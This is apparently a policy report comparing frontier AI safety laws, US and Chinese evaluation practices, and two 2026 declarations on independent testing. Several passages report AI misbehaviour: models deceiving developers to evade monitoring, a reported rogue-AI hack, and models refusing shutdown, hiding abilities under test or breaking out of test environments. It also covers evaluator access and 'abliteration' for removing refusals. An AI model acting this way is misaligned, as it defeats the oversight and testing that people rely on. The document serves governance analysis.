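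These duties put less pressure on developers than the list suggests. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that California can fine, and a trivial sum for the largest. Smaller developers of frontier models must also publish basic facts about each model and report incidents, but the fines apply only to large developers. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, pointed out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state depends on journalists, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions to catch violations.

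The most important gap is that large developers choose their own thresholds for when a model could pose a catastrophic risk. A developer's framework must describe its approach to ten matters, including how it defines these thresholds. The developer must then follow the framework or pay a fine, so promising less makes it easier to comply. New York's requirement to describe these matters "in detail" should make the frameworks longer, but it doesn't make the thresholds stricter.

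An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required more disclosure. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments to that draft would have made developers disclose when a model exceeded one of their capability thresholds, what they had done about it, and whether they could still shut the model down in an emergency. The draft applied to developers with more than $100 million in revenue. The enacted law requires summaries of the risk assessments and their results, which may not show whether a model has crossed a threshold.

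### How far the laws converge

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework and argued that SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, showed that "a meaningful consensus has emerged". Khan (2026) went through the proposal line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* and replied that the existing building blocks, including the state laws, the EU code and companies' voluntary commitments, "do not share definitions, thresholds, or reporting formats".

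California's and New York's laws share definitions almost word for word, including those of "frontier model", "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident". This is poor evidence that the two legislatures reached the same view, because a shared source explains most of what the laws have in common. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York's legislature had passed a different bill. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it or replace the whole text with California's, and the compromise she reached with its sponsor replaced much of it. MultiState reports that the final version dropped third-party audits and whistleblower protections, lowered the fines and kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

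The European rules are more informative because their drafters worked separately and still arrived at a published framework, a risk report for each model and a duty to report incidents. The separation was incomplete, since Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the code's safety chapter. The EU's disclosures are also meant for a different audience. Under the code, the full framework and risk reports go to the EU's AI Office, and the public gets summaries only where publication would help to assess or reduce the risk. In California, the public framework is the main disclosure, and officials receive little that is confidential beyond incident reports and the summaries on internal use. Someone who wants voters to judge the companies would prefer California's version, while someone who wants an expert regulator to spot a dangerous model would prefer the EU's.

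Secrecy remains the least settled point. Khan noted that under OpenAI's federal proposal, a company would write its own framework, report on it and decide what to withhold to protect "security, trade secrets, and proprietary information". She thought these categories broad enough to cover nearly anything, and suggested giving a regulator the unredacted version and appointing someone to settle disputes. The state laws keep the Seoul exceptions but add a duty to explain them. Her criticism applies to these laws as well, because they let the company make the first decision about redactions and provide no procedure for contesting it.

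### A contested term: "critical safety incident"

The duty to report incidents looks like the most concrete part of the state laws, with deadlines in days or hours. What it covers depends on the definition of a "critical safety incident". California and New York list four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
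- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading human control.

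Suppose thieves copy a model's weights and use the model to steal $20 million, but nobody is hurt. The developer has no duty to report this in California or New York, because the theft injured no one and the loss is far below a billion dollars. The EU code would require a report within five days for the theft of the weights alone. SB 53 is also internally inconsistent, because its whistleblower section defines the same term again and includes thefts of weights that lead to loss of property.

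A real case in 2026 exposed a similar gap. An OpenAI system was behind a hack that *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) describes as one of the first by a rogue AI. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the California office that receives incident reports, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The public learned the details from OpenAI and from outside investigators it had given access, who had agreed not to examine whether the company acted appropriately on what it knew, or when it knew it. The case shows roughly how voluntary transparency works under pressure, since OpenAI disclosed a good deal but on terms that excluded the most awkward question.

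The Institute for Law & AI considered whether a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, triggered the reporting duties in California, New York and Illinois, and judged the answer "far from clear". The statutes do not define "loss of control" or "deceptive techniques", and developers must judge for themselves whether an episode shows a "materially increased" risk. A short reporting deadline is of little use if a developer can reasonably conclude that it never applied.

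Such definitions can take years to settle. Khan compares the term with one in a 2022 American law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, April 2026) found no operational criteria for deciding when an incident in one country calls for international coordination. The signatories in Paris recognised "the value" of aligning how they classify incidents, but did not propose a classification.

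SB 53 provides for annual advice on updating its definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not its definition of a "critical safety incident". New York's new office can recommend changes to any part of the state's law in the annual reports it starts publishing in 2028.

### Delay or preparation

The case that earlier voluntary documents prepared the way for disclosure laws is fairly direct. In the findings of SB 53, California's legislature observed that major developers had "already voluntarily established" the use and publication of safety frameworks as best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough. New York's legislature repeated the point. Both legislatures required a document that companies had promised at Seoul and that several had published. The AI Act's preamble cites ethics guidelines written in 2019 by an expert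 group that the European Commission appointed. Those guidelines were one of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues counted.

Some companies also kept their support once the requirements became specific. OpenAI asked for the state requirements to become the foundation of federal law, and in August 2026 it said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards", as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It also had a commercial reason, because its federal plan would override state laws on the same risks and leave it with a single set of rules. Agreement did shrink, however. Meta had made the Seoul commitments but refused to sign the EU code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

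Mittelstadt's worry about delay applies better to other measures than to transparency. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stronger Californian bill that included mandatory audits, a dedicated regulatory board and a ban on deploying certain models. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, he then convened experts who recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as near-term priorities, and SB 53 was an attempt to put their advice into law. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) describes SB 53 as what was politically acceptable in the state, "transparency and incident reporting without substantive safety mandates". On this reading, transparency became law because it was the lowest common denominator, a precise measure that required less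 of developers than the alternatives.

Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes the same choice more favourably, as a way to start with structured disclosure and gather evidence for later rules. That strategy is reasonable if the disclosures reveal what later rules should address. So far, incidents that companies had no duty to report have influenced the debate more than the disclosures have. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, called the law's failure to cover the OpenAI hack a mistake. In September 2026, amid alarm over rogue AI incidents, Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Scandals similarly prompted much of the detailed drafting in medical ethics.

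On balance, the vague word "transparency" helped bring about agreement on the form of disclosure but did little to settle its content. By 2025, legislators could require a published framework and a report on each model without having to invent either. The companies' promises at Seoul seem to have contributed more to this than the ethics guidelines, most of which addressed other problems. We can't know whether laws would have come sooner without the declarations, but there is little sign that legislators were waiting for the declarations to fail before passing these laws.

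Transparency also does better on the threat-model test than its origins in loosely worded ethics principles suggest. Under SB 53, developers must use the same framework and model report to address both a model that helps someone build a biological weapon and a model that escapes its developer's control. The law lacks a common standard for how dangerous a model must be before its developer has to say so.

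## Evaluations in American and Chinese documents

China and the United States both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which includes evaluations among its measures. The documents each country writes for its own companies can help show whether the two had the same tests in mind, because their wording doesn't need a foreign government's approval. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared such documents in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. They were looking for subjects that diplomats could usefully discuss, but their results can also be used to check whether "evaluation" means the same thing in both countries' documents.

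### Forty-four domestic documents

The team gathered 44 documents in April 2024, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American. These included regulations, technical standards, company white papers and the papers in which AI developers describe new models. The team left out international declarations because they wanted to know how each country explains its priorities at home.

Bilingual researchers read the documents line by line and sorted the relevant passages into categories of risk and of governance. This produced 430 quotations, 241 Chinese and 189 American. The researchers then graded the overlap in each category as strong if most or all of the material showed the same understanding, moderate if the two sides shared some understanding but differed in important ways, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

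| Overlap | Risks | Governance approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Limited user transparency; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing stakeholders together |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; poor interpretability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Evaluations; adversarial testing; external auditing; licensing and registration; watermarking |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; information disclosure; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilots and testbeds |

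American and Chinese documents agree more about risks than about how to govern them. Only one of the eight risks has a weak grade for overlap, compared with five of the twelve governance approaches. For example, documents from both countries treat it as a problem when users can't find out how a system works, but they overlap only weakly on requiring anyone to disclose information. Siddiqui and colleagues discuss only the strong and moderate grades in detail, so it is hard to tell whether the two countries understand disclosure differently or just give it different weight.

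For evaluations, a moderate grade meant that both sides wanted tests before and after release, using standard methods. But American documents concentrated on powerful general-purpose models and whether these could help with weapons or cyberattacks, while Chinese requirements applied to AI systems more widely and put more emphasis on politically sensitive content. American documents also treated outside testers as desirable, while Chinese ones tended to offer them as an option for companies that couldn't do the testing themselves.

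These grades are less precise than they look in the table. Two authors graded each overlap separately and discussed their disagreements, but the team did not formally measure how often coders agreed. Another team might have graded some of the moderate overlaps as weak. The mix of sources also differs by country. The American executive branch supplied 161 of the 189 American quotations, many of them from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, while companies supplied nearly half of the Chinese ones. Some of the apparent differences between the countries may therefore come from comparing a presidential order with corporate white papers.

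### Two tests for dangerous chemicals

The American and Chinese documents differ most clearly on chemicals. In April 2024 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published an AI safety benchmark with more than twenty items, including hazardous chemicals. CAICT listed hazardous chemicals under "content security", among violations of laws and regulations such as gambling and pornography. Biden's order called for an assessment of how much AI adds to someone's ability to develop chemical or biological weapons beyond what the internet already offers, and how much the same systems help defenders.

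In a content test, testers send the model a list of prompts and count the forbidden answers. An uplift study compares how well people perform with and without the model. For example, two groups of novices might attempt a harmless task that requires similar skills to a dangerous one, with one group using only the internet and the other using the internet and the model.

Suppose a model passes the content test if it gives forbidden answers to fewer than 5% of prompts, and passes the uplift study if it raises the novices' success rate by less than 10 percentage points. The figures below are invented.

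| | Forbidden answers | Success with internet only | Success with internet and model | Content test | Uplift study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0% | 10% | 40% | passes | fails |
| Model B | 20% | 10% | 11% | fails | passes |

Model A refuses every blunt question about poisons, but it is an excellent chemistry tutor, and a patient novice can get what they need from a series of questions that look innocent individually. Model B readily gives facts about toxic substances, all of which are in any library. Training Model A to refuse more firmly would not help much, because the novice never asks it anything forbidden. A tougher content test, with prompts designed to trick the model past its safeguards, would catch some models like A but still miss this kind of use.

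The two approaches don't conflict, since a developer can run both tests. But a reported result can be ambiguous, because "the model passed its chemical safety evaluation" would be true of Model A under one country's test and of Model B under the other's. Either test would also satisfy a joint promise to evaluate models for chemical risks.

### Why "evaluation" covers so much

The general term "evaluation" does not specify how thorough a test is, what it tests, or what standard it uses. A test may examine a model, a product built around it, or a person using it. The standard of comparison may be a list of banned topics, the internet, or last year's model.

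One remedy is to define narrower types of evaluation. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) excludes benchmarks and covers trials in which researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and measure the difference it makes. Its 33 guidelines deal with problems specific to such trials. For example, the developer may update the model halfway through, or people in the group without AI may use it anyway.

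Researchers often call these trials "uplift studies", but even this narrower term has several meanings. RAND, an American research organisation, has used "uplift" for any improvement in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute has used it for what bad actors could do with AI. A trial of whether lawyers draft contracts faster with AI is therefore an uplift study in RAND's sense but not in the Institute's. Anthropic has a similar focus on weapons but does not define a method. OpenAI rarely uses the word, and then means the improvement from one version of a model to the next. All four organisations are Western and write in English, so translation and rivalry with China can't explain these differences.

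An exact method also doesn't determine the purpose of an evaluation. The guidelines apply to any subject, so researchers could follow all 33 while studying something as harmless as essay writing.

### What government testers have agreed

Government testing bodies have made some progress on shared practice. In November 2024 they set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The members met in San Diego in 2025, and UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises what they agreed.

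Under the eight points, evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start and report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work. They should match test conditions to the purpose. Testing the most a model can do requires effort to draw out its best performance, while testing ordinary use requires realistic conditions. Evaluators should check results for errors, for instance by reading transcripts, and describe each evaluation separately. Main findings should make sense to non-specialists. Results should include estimates of uncertainty and apply beyond the test, and evaluators should consider how models perform in different languages and cultures.

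Several of these points are fairly concrete. Anyone can check whether a report includes an estimate of uncertainty or describes each test separately. The points also seem useful whatever danger one has in mind, because a badly run test misleads everyone. The agreement is therefore real, but it concerns how to test. A content test and an uplift study could both satisfy all eight points, since the network tells evaluators to choose an objective without specifying which one.

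The network lists that choice among its open questions. Members and companies had not settled whether evaluations should rest on a "risk model", a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to real-world harm. Some outside evaluators already work this way, but attendees pointed out that many evaluations, such as public benchmarks, don't measure risk at all. The two chemical tests differ in their risk models. In one, the harm is the model producing illegal material, and in the other it is somebody carrying out an attack.

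Four other questions remained open:

- which tests to put first when money and staff are short
- how much to publish, given that full details of a method could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability
- how flexible a standard report template should be
- how to test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them.

In December 2024, Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation brought together more than 20 specialists from over six countries to discuss testing. The participants found views of AI risk around the world "fundamentally compatible", with different institutions stressing different parts. According to the organizers' summary, formal standards might be premature, and the field would learn more from a variety of approaches. That is a sensible position for researchers who are still learning which tests work, but it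 gives little help to a government that has to decide which models may go on sale.

### What each country tests for now

The American side of the 2024 comparison is badly out of date because President Trump rescinded Biden's order. He signed his own in June 2026, described in *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes opinion piece that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) reposted. The new order directs federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. It concentrates on cybersecurity and rejects any requirement for a licence or prior approval.

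In China, companies must pass a government assessment before they release generative AI services that could sway public opinion. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that a national standard issued in April 2025 specifies what to test and sets numerical thresholds. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that a research centre under the industry ministry was recruiting companies and experts in July 2026 to help build a further benchmark.

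| Rule or programme | What the tests cover | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| China: rules on public AI services, with the 2025 standard | 31 categories of risk, covering content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability | Yes, companies must pass an assessment before release |
| China: the industry ministry's planned benchmark | Content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness | Not yet in use |
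| China: Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, 2025 | Thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control | No, it is an example for developers to follow |
| United States: Trump's order, June 2026 | Mainly cybersecurity | No |
| California and New York: frontier AI laws | Companies' own assessments of help with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Yes for large developers, in New York from January 2027 |

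China's most detailed testing rules therefore concern content and other everyday harms, much as they did in 2024. CAICT drew the same contrast in a November 2025 report, according to a summary in Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. In CAICT's view, Chinese and foreign benchmarks use similar techniques, but foreign ones emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values.

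### Have they converged on a few severe dangers?

The Forbes article says the major powers are beginning to agree about four dangers: cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that people cannot control. It calls testing for dangerous capabilities before release the strongest point of agreement. If so, "evaluation" has gained a shared meaning since 2024, at least for the most advanced models.

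Chinese institutions have moved in this direction. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) in September. It warns that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and easier to carry out at scale. It also describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities when they noticed a test, or broke out of test environments into real outside systems, and says such behaviour makes safety evaluations less reliable. An American safety researcher could have written much of that passage. In the same month, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the country's AI regulator had raised concerns about loss of control and about AI combined with biology.

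Some of the tests have changed too. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models for dangers including weapons, self-replication and deception, and its findings resembled those of Western laboratories, according to the newsletter Import AI. CAICT tested 15 open-source Chinese coding models and rated two of them high-risk. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. That success rate addresses the question in Biden's order much more directly than a count of forbidden answers does, but calculating the uplift would also require knowing how often similar people succeed without the model.

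But the article overstates how much of this testing is mandatory. It says that Shanghai AI Laboratory "requires" tests for extreme risks before release, but the laboratory's framework, written with Concordia AI, is a voluntary example for other developers. Zhang and colleagues also see global convergence, around company policies that tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities. Yet they mainly recommend that Chinese regulators require evaluations for catastrophic risks, which suggests that regulators don't already do so. They judge that current Chinese measures mainly target content and security harms. TC260's framework has covered weapons and loss of control since before the 2026 edition, but they describe it as non-binding guidance.

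The four dangers also get very unequal attention. Trump's order is mostly about one of them. CAICT's November 2025 report did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and it ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because CAICT considered it unlikely in the near term. Siddiqui and colleagues had found little Chinese recognition of persuasion as a dangerous capability, and Biden's order did not mention it either. The Chinese trend has not been steady. According to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, CAICT's first benchmark tested models for an "appeal for power" and an "inclination for anti-humanity", but the May 2025 update reported results only on hallucination, the tendency to make things up.

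Where the tests do match, copying is part of the reason, although the Forbes article describes the common elements as "emerging independently" in several capitals. Tencent's white papers were already citing American evaluations in 2024, and CAICT's report refers to risk assessment frameworks from the EU, the UK and major developers. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the Shanghai laboratory's evaluations as building on global best practices. Andrew Yao, one of the founders of IDAIS, is also prominent in the association that China presents as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Borrowing a test doesn't make it a bad one, and running it on 20 models takes more conviction than signing a declaration. But the Chinese and American versions are not independent evidence that the test is worthwhile.

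On balance, the two countries are closest on cyberattacks, which worry both governments and which CAICT has already tested for in some detail. Both are also concerned about biological weapons and loss of control, and some of their researchers share methods, but by mid-2026 neither national government had made tests for these dangers compulsory. They differ most on the purpose of testing. A Chinese company that fails its assessment may not release its service to the public, whereas Trump's order avoids giving the government the power to block a release. These positions conflict in the sense the reading test requires, because an evaluation cannot be both a condition of release and purely voluntary.

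Official talks have not closed these gaps. When the two governments discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts to talk about extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). In September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a new dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House announced that both sides would now call the technology "super intelligence", but *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, calls it artificial intelligence throughout. Neither account mentions joint tests, and Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for either side to use the channel.

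## Independent evaluation in two declarations of autumn 2026

The Call for Control and the Paris Declaration appeared seven weeks apart, and both favour letting outsiders evaluate frontier models. The Paris Declaration is worded much more loosely. Only political leaders signed the Call, while the Paris signatories included companies that would have to give the evaluators access. Those companies may have loosened the wording, but the difference in signatories alone does not show that.

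### Where the texts came from

Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish president Alexander Stubb initiated the Call, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reported that Støre was already in close contact with foreign colleagues on 16 September, five days before publication. The week before, Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, had publicly warned about the speed of AI development. Støre said that if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, governments would have stepped in. So people inside AI companies had some influence on the Call, although no company signed it.

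The Paris Declaration came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November. About fifty people took part in Paris or by video, including the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The declaration describes what "today's discussions" highlighted, but the French presidency published it the same evening, so most of it was probably drafted beforehand.

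The published copies differ slightly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy add "verification" to that list. The word may have been a last-minute addition that made the text firmer, but Canada may equally have posted a version from which it had been removed.

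On 30 September, between the two declarations, leading AI firms signed a "moral" accord on self-regulation at the White House, according to Euronews' *Les géants de l'IA signent à la Maison-Blanche un accord "moral" d'autocontrôle* (2026). A company that had just promised to regulate itself might well have resisted stricter wording in Paris, regardless of who else was signing.

### Who signed what

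| Governments | |
|---|---|
| Signed both | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway |
| Signed the Call at its launch, but not the Paris Declaration | Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates; also the European Commission |
| Signed the Paris Declaration, but not the Call at its launch | France, Japan, Sierra Leone, the United Kingdom |

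Both texts remained open to further endorsements. France has since endorsed the Call, and the Paris list changed within a day. Canada's copy lists six governments and ten companies. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' copy adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI, a Japanese developer. The other nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

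The Paris Declaration is more loosely worded than the Call, but fewer than half as many governments signed it, which is the opposite of what we would expect if loose wording attracted signatures. One reason may be that the Call's firmest sentence is about what companies should do, so endorsing it commits a prime minister to little. The timing may also have helped, since the Call appeared around the UN General Assembly, when many leaders were already in New York.

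Governments' absences are also hard to interpret. When France did not join the Call in September, Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* cautioned that not joining was different from opposing it, and seven weeks later France hosted a declaration that cited the Call approvingly. The United Kingdom had its own plan. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming G20 presidency (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

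The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign in Paris, and press reports at the time gave no reasons. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, so the organisers had not left the United States out.

### The two clauses compared

| | Call for Control | Paris Declaration, developers' clause |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Companies, none of which signed | "Developers of frontier models" |
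| Duty | Adopt safety protocols that include testing and independent evaluation | "Support" evaluation by qualified independent evaluators |
| Timing | Before deployment, at least for testing | None given |
| Access | "Sufficient access to assess risks" | Not mentioned |
| Hedges | None | "Where appropriate", "proportionate to the risk", "as appropriate", "consistent with existing practices and arrangements" |
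| If a model does badly | Nothing specified | Nothing specified |
| If a company refuses | Nothing specified | Nothing specified |

The Call is firmer, but its wording is ambiguous. The version from the President of the Republic of Finland calls for "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", where "mandatory" and "pre-deployment" could describe only the testing or the independent evaluation as well. Stanciuc paraphrased this as mandatory testing before launch plus an assessment by outside experts. On that reading, the outside assessment could take place after release.

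"Mandatory" is also an odd word to use in a request to companies. Legislatures can make tests mandatory, but the Call asks companies to include mandatory tests in their own safety protocols. It asks governments for common standards, but not explicitly for a law. A company could argue that it had met the request by making the tests compulsory for its own staff.

The qualifiers in the Paris declaration leave little of the duty to seek independent evaluation. Making evaluation "proportionate to the risk" avoids a month of outside testing for a minor update, but the developer has to estimate the risk before it knows how much evaluation is proportionate. If its own tests wrongly suggest that a model is safe, it will conclude that the model needs little outside checking, even though a second opinion would be most useful in that case.

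"Consistent with existing practices and arrangements" can mean at least two things. It may protect the contracts and security rules under which some companies already work with outside testers. Or it may mean that nobody has to do more than they do now, so a developer that has never admitted an outside evaluator could continue to admit none. The sentence also contains both "where appropriate" and "as appropriate", which adds nothing to the meaning. The repetition suggests that more than one person inserted a qualification, though it could be careless editing.

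The declaration doesn't make clear which companies have the duty, because it doesn't define a frontier model. Its signatories include Synthesia, which makes video software, and Hugging Face, which is best known for hosting other people's models. Either could plausibly say that the clause doesn't apply to it.

Within two days, people were reading the promise differently. Macron announced that everybody had committed to better "independent and public" evaluation of the most advanced models' risks. Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, wrote that the companies would permit "some independent testing". Macron had a success to advertise, so his version was bound to be generous. But the text supports both summaries because it leaves the amount of testing open, which is what we would expect if safety measures recur because they are vague.

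### Did the companies dilute the text?

The Paris Declaration mentions independent evaluation twice. In a clause that begins "We commit", all the signatories promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation", and they do not qualify this with "where appropriate". The hedges appear a few lines later, where the developers state what they will do themselves. The companies at Seoul had also accepted independent evaluation only "as appropriate", so leading developers have now signed two texts that qualify it.

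However, the joint clause requires less than its adjectives suggest. It applies to standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised, so it requires nothing where no such standards exist. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and the federal government's scheme for testing models before release is voluntary. Both companies face binding rules in Europe, but they would have to follow those even without the declaration.

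The Paris text does, however, contain one commitment that the Call lacks. Developers promise to build in ways of switching off whatever is "within their control", even while they are still training a model or using it only in-house. The Call's demand for testing before deployment might not cover a model used only in-house. If the companies had been free to weaken anything they disliked, one might expect this commitment to include a "where appropriate" too.

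But this promise may be easy to keep. A company can usually switch off its own servers, and the clause doesn't specify when it must do so. The words "within their control" also exclude copies of a model that other people have downloaded and run. For those copies, the developers only "acknowledge" a risk from "abliteration", a way of altering a model so that it stops refusing requests. Independent evaluation is harder for companies to accept because outsiders examine unreleased products and may publish embarrassing results. The companies may have left the shutdown promise firm because they minded it less.

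A larger difficulty is that the Call makes demands of others, whereas the Paris signatories bind themselves. People are generally stricter about others' duties than their own, and the leaders who signed the Call seem to be too. They want testing by companies to be "mandatory" but ask UN members, including their own countries, only to "explore creating" an international institution. In Paris, policymakers likewise "recognize the need" for laws on who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, but they don't promise to pass any. Governments don't always hedge their own duties, though, since the policymakers in Paris committed outright to confidential channels for whistleblowers.

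Comparing the two declarations therefore can't show whether the Paris hedges come from the influence of companies or from the caution of anybody who has to keep a promise. A better test would be to ask the companies to sign the Call's sentence unchanged, or to ask governments to promise independent evaluation of AI systems they run themselves. If governments also added "where appropriate", the Paris hedges would be weak evidence about companies in particular.

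Governments may also have wanted gentle wording for the companies' sake. The signatories include prominent developers from France (Mistral) and Canada (Cohere). The Paris text gives "wider adoption of AI" as a reason for independent evaluation, and says that clearer laws on responsibility should give companies "legal certainty for their economic development". A French or Canadian official could have proposed the hedges without a company asking for them.

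Six of the companies that accepted the Paris wording have accepted firmer terms elsewhere. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Cohere, Domyn, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI as signatories of the EU's code of practice, which has fairly detailed rules on outside evaluators. They had a stronger incentive to sign the code, because it gave them a recognised way to comply with a law that carries fines. Google signed the code too, so a general objection to outside evaluation is unlikely to explain its absence from Paris.

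The companies' participation probably explains some of the hedging, since the qualifications apply specifically to their own duty. Calling this dilution is slightly misleading, though, because no company had accepted the Call's stronger version. The Paris text turned a demand into a promise and dropped much of the demand's content. Stanciuc reported that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth, and Scott found it unclear how anyone would enforce it. Both criticisms apply at least as well to the Call.

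### What "sufficient access" could mean

The Call's most useful addition is its demand that evaluators get "sufficient access to assess risks". How much access is sufficient depends on what the evaluator is trying to find out.

- The cheapest arrangement gives evaluators the interface that customers will use. They can see how the finished product responds, including what it refuses to do.
- A version of the model with fewer safeguards shows what it is capable of if somebody tricks it or steals it.
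- The model's written reasoning, where it produces any, may show whether it has noticed that it is being tested.
- Access to the weights lets evaluators retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities, or study what happens inside it.
- Internal documents and interviews with staff let them check the company's claims about its own monitoring and security.

Suppose evaluators put 200 questions about dangerous pathogens to a model through the customer interface, and it answers none of them. They can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is declining to share it. They then put the same questions to a version without safeguards, and it gives correct and dangerous answers to 120. In this invented example, the model looks harmless under the first kind of access and alarming under the second. Both results are accurate, but the second also shows that the model's safety depends almost entirely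 on its safeguards, so the evaluators would want to test those next.

Companies have good reasons to limit access to their models. Each outsider who holds the weights or a version without safeguards is another person a thief could steal them from, and evaluators may also work for competitors. But if the developer alone decides how much access is sufficient, it can give evaluators too little to find a problem and then truthfully report that independent experts found none.

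*Frontier AI Auditing*, published by Brundage and colleagues in January 2026, proposed a scale that would make such differences visible. Its four AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence an outside audit can justify. Level 1 is an audit of limited length and access, similar to the outside testing that leading developers already arrange. Higher levels require deeper access and stronger evidence. Level 4 involves continuous checking that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditors, which could make it suitable for verifying a treaty.

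Neither declaration uses the scale, but it helps to show how much their requirements could differ. Support for evaluation "consistent with existing practices" might mean Level 1, or less for a company that currently does less. "Sufficient access to assess risks" could justify a higher level, especially if one of the risks is that the company's own account is wrong. Under the Call, any new international institution should also "enable verification". States that distrusted one another would presumably want something close to Level 4 before relying on that verification. A declaration that named a level would remove much of this ambiguity, but some of the present signatories would probably refuse to sign it.

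The EU's code is more specific about access. Once a model is on the market, the developer must give independent evaluators free access to its most capable version, to the version with the fewest safeguards, and to the reasoning of both where available. The developer may not train on the evaluators' inputs and results without their permission. But the code requires "adequate" access for an "adequate" number of evaluators, so people can still disagree about how much is enough. A developer might consider remote access through an interface adequate, while an evaluator looking for hidden goals might want the weights. The code lets the developer choose between several methods, including an interface.

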